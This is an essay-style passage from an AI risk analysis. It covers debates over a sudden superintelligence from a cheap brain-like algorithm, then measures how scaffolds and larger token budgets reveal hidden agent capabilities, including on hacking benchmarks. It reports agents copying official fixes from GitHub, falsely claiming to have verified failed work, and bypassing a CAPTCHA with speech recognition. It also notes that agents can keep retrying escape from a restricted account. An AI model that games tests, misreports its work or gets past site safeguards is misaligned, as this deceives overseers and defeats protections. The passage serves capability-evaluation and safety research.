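The most detailed criticism came from Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt expects weaker versions of a new algorithm to come first, and expects people to combine them with LLMs. Greenblatt also expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. An algorithm with a simple core may still take many years to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, but developing them still took many years.

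Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. In Go, ten times more computing bought roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would therefore take around 30 to 300 times more computing. For AI at the level of top humans, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate the same climb takes

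10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more computing.

If the $13,000 run produced a system at the level of a skilled human, a run that produced a strongly superhuman system would cost about $500 million. A small group could still build something remarkable, but it would probably notice how capable its system was long before it had a superintelligence.

Byrnes replied that a version weaker than LLMs would not impress anyone, so the early stages would give no warning. He also thought that adding imitation would hold back a brain-like AI. He compared LLMs to the older Go programs that AlphaGo overtook. Greenblatt answered that this comparison implies a very different future, in which LLMs first automate a large share of human work and the new AI, using vast computing resources, then overtakes them.

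Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many inventions that were each useful alone. Researchers might find a few of them, get a modest AGI, and then need a long time to find the rest. But someone else pointed out that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. This seems to me the better argument for a surprise, because it explains how people copying the brain could succeed suddenly even though the brain evolved gradually.

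In 2026 Byrnes returned to the dispute in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from that period in small experiments and found that they accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10. Byrnes attributes most of the remainder to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes that matter more as models grow. He concludes that researchers usually get close to the limit of a given approach quickly, and would do so with brain-like AI too. He admits that the analogy is not very strong and that he has never trained an LLM.

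This evidence only partly supports Byrnes's case. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so small experiments understate it. If a new algorithm behaved the same way, a group that ran only small experiments would underrate it, as Byrnes expects. But the group would need large computers to get the dangerous version, which undermines his claim about cost.

### Language models since 2025

One objection is that LLMs will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes replied that they would not, and that everyone would find out fairly soon. LLM progress has since sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

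On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

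Part of Byrnes's example still holds. Mathematicians searched for 167 years without finding the proof that Claude helped to find, so capable people can miss a solution for a long time. His doubt about money looks weaker, since huge investment in AI led to a proof 17 months after he wrote, although little of that money went into the problem itself. The proof also does not look elegant in hindsight. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI has 900 pages, and mathematicians are still checking it.

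The proof does not refute the claim that a better algorithm exists. Byrnes's test for AGI is whether a system can carry out a long project alone, and Claude had Alpöge's help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and how he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams also thinks this kind of ability might not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

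Byrnes had restated his view four months earlier, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He thought mathematicians could quickly understand the LLM results of the time using their existing concepts, whereas AlphaZero had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go and chess in 72 hours. The Riemann proof may test this view. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If readers find either in Alpöge's proof, that will count against Byrnes. But he concedes that his view is hard to turn into predictions about what LLMs will do, so even a very impressive result may not settle the matter.

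The proof more seriously weakens Byrnes's claim about research tools. When critics suggested that LLMs would discover the new algorithm themselves, he replied that LLMs would help in the way that Google or PyTorch, a programming library, does. But an LLM has supplied a crucial step in a famous proof, which neither of those tools has done. LLMs could make a small group more likely to discover the algorithm by giving it research labour it could never hire. Large companies would probably discover it first, though, because they have stronger models and can run many more copies.

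No small group has shown an algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes. This is little evidence against him, because he expects such an algorithm to look irrelevant until shortly before the end of its development, and he gave a range of roughly 5 to 25 years for its arrival. For the same reason, a year without visible progress doesn't support his view either.

### If many people could build it

Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence. Bergal (2020) had a similar worry in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe version. This is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and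 if organizations can't keep their software secret for long. It is also more likely if individuals' computing power grows quickly while unsafe AGI needs only a straightforward extension of existing techniques. Byrnes's algorithm would meet most of these conditions.

One reply to Bergal was that a few actors will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of those few probably will. Another commenter thought that actors able to build unaligned AGI might, on average, have only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, perhaps because of laws or awareness of the danger. If 100 such actors decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 10,000 actors, the expected number who build it is 100. A third participant doubted the 1 in 100 estimate because they had met two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do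 it.

The cost of catching up could fall quickly even if a large company came first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to an existing level of capability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. If the central rate held for three years, a billion-dollar training run would cost $125,000. At the low end of the range, the same fall would take 13 years.

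Unlike Byrnes's first group, later builders would already have seen what such a system can do. They could still misjudge whether their own system was safe, but that would be a mistake about its propensities rather than its capabilities. Bergal's scenario could therefore produce many dangerous systems but few that are more capable than their builders realize. If the first builder kept the result secret, however, anyone who found the method independently would have no example to learn from.

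## How much the scaffold changes what a model can do

If a small developer builds an agent from an existing model and it can do more than they expected, the scaffold is one likely reason. Researchers have measured the scaffold's effect by changing it while keeping the model fixed. Some found almost no difference in success rates, and others found gaps of nearly 40 percentage points.

### How three common scaffolds work

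Suppose the hobbyist has a spreadsheet of twelve hard drives and wants to know how many are out of warranty. The answer must be a single number, and the warranty terms are on the makers' websites. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds that would handle this question differently.

In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and every result goes into one growing record. Given a hobbyist's spreadsheet of drives, for example, the model opens the file, reads the columns, looks up the first maker, reads the page and decides what to do next, until it submits an answer. If the purchase dates turn out to be on a second sheet, it can adjust at once. But after forty web pages, it may have lost track of two drives, or it may submit a paragraph when the hobbyist wanted a number.

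A planner-then-executor scaffold uses the same model in two roles. The planner, which has no tools, reads the question and writes a detailed list of steps, including the format of the answer. The executor starts with a fresh prompt containing the plan and carries it out with tools. The plan stays in its prompt even after many failed searches, so the executor can finish a task on which ReAct loses track of the goal. But the planner can't open files, so if it assumes the wrong layout for a spreadsheet, the run can fail where ReAct would have succeeded.

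The planner-actor-rater scaffold adds a check at the end. The planner writes a short list of next steps, the actor works through them with tools and submits an answer, and the rater decides whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If the rater sees that the actor counted only eleven drives, it rejects the answer and explains why, and the planner revises the plan. The actor is also prompted to build on earlier findings and not to repeat actions that failed. This scaffold can help a model complete a task when its first answer contains an error that it can catch on review. However, one model plays all three roles, so the rater may share the misunderstanding that caused the actor's error.

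METR's Triframe scaffold checks each action instead of the final answer. As METR describes it, an adviser first suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, several more rate them, and the scaffold runs only the highest-rated action. This can stop a bad command before it runs, which helps most when a mistake is hard to undo.

### The first estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews published ways of improving a finished model. Scaffolding is one of the five types it covers, alongside tool use, prompting, choosing among several solutions and generating better training data. The paper compares methods by how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Most were worth more than a 5-fold increase and some more than a 20-fold one, which matches the range of five to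 twenty times that AISI repeats.

The conversion depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. If a benchmark score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a method that adds Δ points is worth a factor of

10^(Δ/s)

With s = 10, a gain of 7 points corresponds to a factor of 5, and a gain of 13 points to a factor of 20. On a benchmark where s = 20, a gain of 7 points corresponds to a factor of 2.2. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people tend to publish methods that worked, so the paper's figures better indicate what a good enhancement can achieve than what a hobbyist's first attempt will.

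In an early experiment in 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. With a basic scaffold, OpenAI's further training from the raw model to the June 2023 version raised the success rate by 26 points to about 30 percent. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Together these added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

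Many of the gains in the 2023 review came from giving a model a tool or method it had lacked, such as a web browser. METR's 8-point gain was over a model that could already run commands. Like METR's study, later studies mostly compare one working agent with another.

### Starace's study of GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for testing general-purpose assistants. The questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. Five models were to attempt each question three times in each of the three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace published the predictions before collecting the data.

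The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. It leaves out runs that a software defect ruined. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst scaffolds and the gap between the two scaffolds that write a plan first.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap between the planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
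| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

Opus had the largest gap, 28 points. Someone who tested it only in ReAct would have thought it much weaker than GPT-5.5, but in its best scaffold it was slightly ahead. Yet ReAct made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per question across the models on the harder level, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. When a tool returned an error, ReAct reached the right answer 38 percent of the time, compared with 57 and 51 percent for the other two. Starace suggests that a rater can redirect a run after an error and that a written plan can survive one, but did not test either explanation.

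Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held among Anthropic's Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But Opus had the largest gap of all on the harder questions.

However, the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace therefore regards the comparison between the planning scaffolds as the clean test of structure. Haiku's gap stays at 26 points in that comparison, but Opus's shrinks from 28 to 1, so much of the headline result may be an effect of the browser. The failed prediction also looks better for the Claude models, whose gaps fall from 26 to 3 to 1 as the models get stronger, although Gemini's 11-point gap does not fit the pattern.

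The defect makes the Claude figures even less certain. Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that its programming library could not read, which ruined 314 runs, all of them using Claude models in the planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Leaving them out, as the table does, may make the planning scaffolds look better than they are, because the defect affected runs long enough for the software to have trimmed their history, and the questions in those runs were probably harder than average. The true gap for Opus, including the effect of the tools, is probably between 14 and 28 points.

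Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, because costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. A model with reasoning on already writes something like a plan before it acts, so an explicit planner would probably add less. Most hobbyists use models with reasoning on, so these gaps are likely to be overestimates for them.

### Comparisons that found little difference

METR's February 2026 test compared two commercial coding agents with METR's own scaffolds. Claude Code was compared with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both agents have long prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list.

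METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the score each time to judge whether the differences between scaffolds were real. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of these samples (50.7 percent), and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone watching. METR also thought its adaptation of the two products was rough and that better prompts might help moderately.

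A finding of "no clear difference" does not rule out a useful difference. METR acknowledged that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might do better in Codex, but doubted that this would more than double the length of task the agent could handle. At the 2025 rate of progress, a doubling took about three and a half months.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports results for two models, each run in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48, 50 and 50 percent of the tasks in the three scaffolds, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38, 46 and 46 percent. Even MiniMax's 8-point gap is uncertain, since its 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

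The scaffolds differed far more in how much text they used. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and companies charge by the token. Goose, which used the fewest, took about 28,000 tokens per solved task with Qwen, while OpenCode took 1.15 million, or 41 times as many. OpenCode used only slightly more turns, so Vats and Golev think the difference more likely comes from how much text each turn carries and how each scaffold counts tokens. They took Goose's total from a different kind of record, so part of the gap could come from the counting method. OpenCode had no limit on turns, while the other two scaffolds stopped at 40, but most of OpenCode's runs ended before that.

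The ratio between two scaffolds' token counts can also differ from the ratio between their costs, because companies charge much less for text that the model has recently read. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) priced each run at the companies' list prices. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

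Liu and Han also tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, rerunning the same setup changed the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13 percent, and switching models changed 26 percent. No scaffold was consistently ahead across the seven models.

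Chance can make one scaffold look better than another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on the full 500 tasks, and the scores of identical runs varied by 2.2 to 6 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A hobbyist who tries a new scaffold once on twenty tasks therefore learns very little about whether it is better.

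### Why the results differ

Noise cannot explain all the differences in scores between scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, solved 63.5 percent of tasks in a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves and 34.9 percent in a more elaborate one. Each figure is an average of ten runs, with a spread of little more than a percentage point. This is probably the best-measured large gap in the literature.

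The disagreement comes partly from differences in the tasks. An agent can fix a bug with only a command line, which lets it read files, change them and run tests. Its performance on GAIA questions depends on what kind of web access it has and which file types it can open, so differences in tools directly affect the score. Web access can also inflate a coding score. In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that 71 percent of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and disabled internet access.

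A scaffold's measured benefit also depends on the baseline. METR compared each commercial product with a scaffold that already suited the model, since in preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Codex looks much stronger against a simpler baseline, so it can be no better than Triframe and still be much better than a bare loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5 scores 33.9 percent on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent with Codex. The entries are public submissions, not results from a controlled experiment, but a gap of nearly 16 points is hard to attribute to luck alone.

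The fit between model and scaffold probably matters most. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested newer models on 63 difficult command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 57 percent in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30 percent in a lean one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60 percent there and 49 percent in OpenHands. The researchers ran each task only once, so the figures are imprecise, but a reversal this large is well outside the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, even allowing for the smaller set of tasks.

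*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across seven scaffolds and ten models. On office and software tasks, nine of the models scored 5 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, a small Qwen model, scored between 58 and 65 in five scaffolds but 34 and 26 in the other two. In these results, stronger models depended less on the scaffold, as Starace had predicted. But when Yao and colleagues counted only tasks completed in full, the strongest model's score still varied by 9 points across scaffolds.

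Large differences in performance between scaffolds often come from small faults. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in a picture. In both PI and a scaffold called openJiuwen, the model wrote a script for an image editor but left out the command that closes the program, so the editor never closed. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the model received no response and the run expired after 40 minutes. openJiuwen timed out the command after 300 seconds and reported this to the model, which then found its mistake and finished the task in a total of 11 minutes.

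OpenHands has a different weakness in that it ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This happened 55 times, and in 48 of those cases Kimi was sending an edit command without its required text. Liu and Han found a similar fault in OpenCode, which trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but by less than 2 on a larger set.

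These cases suggest that most large gaps come from a poor match between model and scaffold lowering the score, rather than an unusually good match raising it. Starace's results fit this reading. The three strongest models scored between 82 and 86 percent on the harder questions with their best scaffolds, but between 56 and 76 percent with ReAct. A good scaffold seems to bring a model to a level it also reaches with several others.

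A hobbyist who already has a decent scaffold is unlikely to gain much by switching to another. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with a fixed model, and in their own test a year-old release of Claude Code scored within one task of the current one. But a hobbyist whose scaffold suits her model badly may misjudge what the model can do. If she adds a time limit to her shell, or switches to a model that happens to fit, her agent may suddenly improve by 20 points or more, and she would have no particular reason to repeat the tests it failed before.

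A scaffold can also change what the model attempts. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the runs ended there. The third scaffold, openJiuwen, automatically sends a message to continue whenever a model stops without marking the task complete. After two such messages, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and finished the task.

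The model had this ability in all three scaffolds, but its propensity to use it changed. Someone who had watched it hand back the CAPTCHA could easily have concluded that it couldn't solve one. The automatic message appeared in 9 of this model's 120 tasks in that set, and this was the only task where it made the difference against both other scaffolds, so such cases look rare. But a hobbyist whose agent keeps stopping early is likely to add a message telling it to keep going.

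The newer studies do not refute the figure of five to twenty times, and a hobbyist may still gain that much when she moves from a chat window to an agent. But on tasks of moderate length, further gains are usually smaller, and they depend so much on the pairing of model and scaffold that no single multiplier describes them.

### Adding up the successes of many scaffolds

Some researchers look for hidden ability by pooling results, counting a task as solvable if any scaffold solved it. In *ReCreate*, a paper on scaffolds written by AI, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o on the same 300 bug-fixing tasks. The best agent solved 147 tasks, but together the five solved 184, and only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds designed by people leave a good deal of performance unused, since the same model solved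 37 more tasks in other scaffolds.

Some of those 37 were surely real. Hao and colleagues describe agents that fixed a bug correctly but saved the change in a way that left the grader an empty file. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by over 2 percent, so a scaffold with that check will succeed on some tasks where others fail.

But pooling also counts lucky runs. Suppose one scaffold always solves 48 of the bugs, solves another 141 half the time, and never solves the rest. A single run would solve about 118. Over five identical runs, the numbers that it solves at least once and every time would be

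at least once: 48 + 141 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 185

every time: 48 + 141 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 52

These are almost exactly the figures that Hao and colleagues found with five different scaffolds, which solved between 102 and 147 bugs each. The best scaffold's 147 is about five standard deviations above 118, so luck does not explain its lead over the others. But until someone reruns that scaffold, we can't tell whether the difference between 147 and 184 has anything to do with scaffolds.

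Bjarnason and colleagues reran a single scaffold, with a different model and the full 500 tasks. Their agent solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average run and 37 percent in its best run. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. Repeating the same scaffold thus solved over two fifths more tasks than its best run did, whereas Hao and colleagues gained only a quarter by adding four other scaffolds to their best one.

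A fairer test is whether the same scaffold wins the same tasks twice. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models. Among tasks that only one of two scaffolds solved in each round, the same scaffold won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7. When two different models used the same scaffold, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These samples are small, but they provide no evidence that each scaffold is consistently better at particular tasks.

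Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, pooled models instead of scaffolds. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks and asked how much a perfect selector could reduce errors compared with the best single model. Sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would cut errors by an average of 54 percent. Looking at all the answers and picking a correct one whenever there was one would cut them by 82 percent. That 82 percent is a reduction in errors, although the paper's subtitle describes it as the share of model performance that benchmarks miss. Average accuracy rose from 82.4 to 95.2 percent.

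Fowler and colleagues accounted for luck in the first of these figures. If 21 models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, and each tries it ten times, the luckiest will succeed in about 79 percent of its attempts on average, and a naive selector would mistake it for a specialist. They corrected for this bias statistically and found that it had inflated accuracy by only about 1.2 percent on average, since models don't have an even chance on most questions.

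The 82 percent figure has a different weakness. With k attempts by each model, where model l succeeds with probability π_l, the chance that at least one attempt is right is

1 − ∏(1 − π_l)^k

At k = 10 there are 210 attempts. If every model has a 1 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the formula gives 88 percent, so the question counts as mostly solved. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the pooled score reached 100 percent with one attempt from each of the 21 models, but 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8 percent of the time.

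Someone has to identify the correct attempt, and Fowler and colleagues state that they assume a judge who makes no errors and costs nothing. The agent is a poor judge of its own work. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them the agent ended with a report, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to build a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. The agent compared its own model at one frame with the console's output at another, measured no difference and declared the result perfect.

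For research questions or business advice, then, a hobbyist cannot achieve the pooled score, because she would not know which of 210 answers to believe. The assumption that a correct answer can be recognised is much more reasonable when the task itself shows whether an attempt worked, as when a program passes its tests or a password opens an account. An agent can keep trying such tasks until it succeeds, without help from its builder. Pooled results come closest to describing what her agent can do on these tasks, which include some she would most want to know about, such as getting out of a restricted account.

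## Abilities that appear only in long or expensive runs

A builder can also make an agent more capable without changing the model or the scaffold, by letting it work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested this on narrow hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

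### How extra computing helps

On a hard task, an agent uses much of its token budget reading files, running commands and retrying after errors, and a low token limit stops it before it finishes. AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks, and found that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person would take. A task that would take that person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions.

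Long runs outgrow the model's context window, so many scaffolds use *compaction*. The model summarizes its work so far, and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. The agent can then continue for days, but the summary may omit a detail the agent needs later, as *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write code for graphics chips, points out.

With extra computing, an agent can also produce more answers. If it is allowed to submit repeatedly, it can correct a wrong answer or try another approach, and if it gets feedback on each answer, it can tell whether to keep looking. A builder can also use the same amount of computing for several independent attempts, which helps if an early mistake spoiled the first one.

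Short attempts can't always replace a long one, however. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens a given task needs varies fairly little between successful runs. They approximate the chance of success on one task by an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the budget. A simple curve of this kind is

C(b) = 1 / (1 + (b₀/b)^k)

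where b₀ is the budget at which the agent succeeds half the time and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose b₀ is 20 million tokens and k is 4. A run with 40 million tokens succeeds 94 percent of the time, but a run with 1 million has a chance of about 1 in 160,000. A hundred runs of that length would almost certainly all fail. A hobbyist can find a one-in-ten ability by repeating her trial, but repetition does not help if every trial is too short.

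b₀ varies between tasks, so the average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly with the budget. AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points.

### The AI Security Institute's study

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements, which cover 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran six of the models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. For the other two benchmarks, both about hacking, they reused AISI's earlier results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

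In the main experiment, every model ran in the same plain ReAct scaffold with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Runs could use 50 million tokens on the hacking puzzles and up to 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The scaffold summarised older text once the record passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if a second model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

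McFadyen and colleagues ran each task in the main experiment five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

The table compares the budget typical of published tests with the larger budget in the study. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses points on its own scale.

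| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
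| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise. Their margins (±10.4 and ±11.0 points) are almost as wide as the gains, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the published range, so the typical budget was already large. AISI's summary starts lower and reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A hobbyist's trial is probably closer to 1 million tokens than to 16 million, so the 25 percent figure is more relevant to her.

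To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score with the full budget B, and g is the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. A curve counted as level if g was below 1. This is a lenient test of whether a model is still improving, since a gain of just over 0.3 points in the last doubling of the budget is enough to pass.

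By that test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were also still improving. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been too weak to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing a high share of the steps. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

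Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off before the typical budget, but without feedback only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved tasks that older models could not, and on every benchmark except HealthBench they were more consistent on tasks they could solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in this comparison.

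Newer models also made better use of a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues split each budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any of them solved it. This raised the average score by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 on the three benchmarks where the agent uses tools. Splitting the budget tended to help newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A builder who upgrades the model but keeps the same quick trial may therefore miss more of the model's abilities than before.

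Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Feedback made a clear difference on two of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

Even the scores without feedback are generous, because the study credits a run if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. However, a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark might have produced higher scores, and McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

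### A short trial before a long deployment

Suppose the hobbyist tries her agent for ten minutes and then leaves it running for a week. The code is the same, so she has no obvious reason to think her trial is out of date. But the agent's budget, b in C(m, h, b, t), is now far larger than it was in the trial. To learn beforehand what the agent can do with that budget, she would need a trial about as long as the deployment.

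McFadyen and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of work on TerminalBench takes about 1 million tokens. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that read 320.7 million tokens in 24 hours while trying to grow a small app business. A developer who tested an agent for ten minutes and then ran it at that rate would use about 300 times as many tokens on the first day as in the test. The difference is greater still if the test was a single question in a chat window. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents use 3,500 times more tokens on coding tasks than a model uses on a typical one-round reasoning task.

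AISI's hacking figures show what such a difference could mean. Suppose the hobbyist caps her trial at 2.5 million tokens per task, as AISI did in its earlier research, and her agent later spends 50 million on one problem. The budget grows 20-fold and the length of task grows 7-fold, from 2 hours to 14. If length grows as a power of the budget between those two points, which is my assumption, then

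H(b) = 2 hours × (b / 2.5 million)^0.65

because 20^0.65 is about 7. Each doubling of the budget then makes the longest reliable task about 1.6 times longer.

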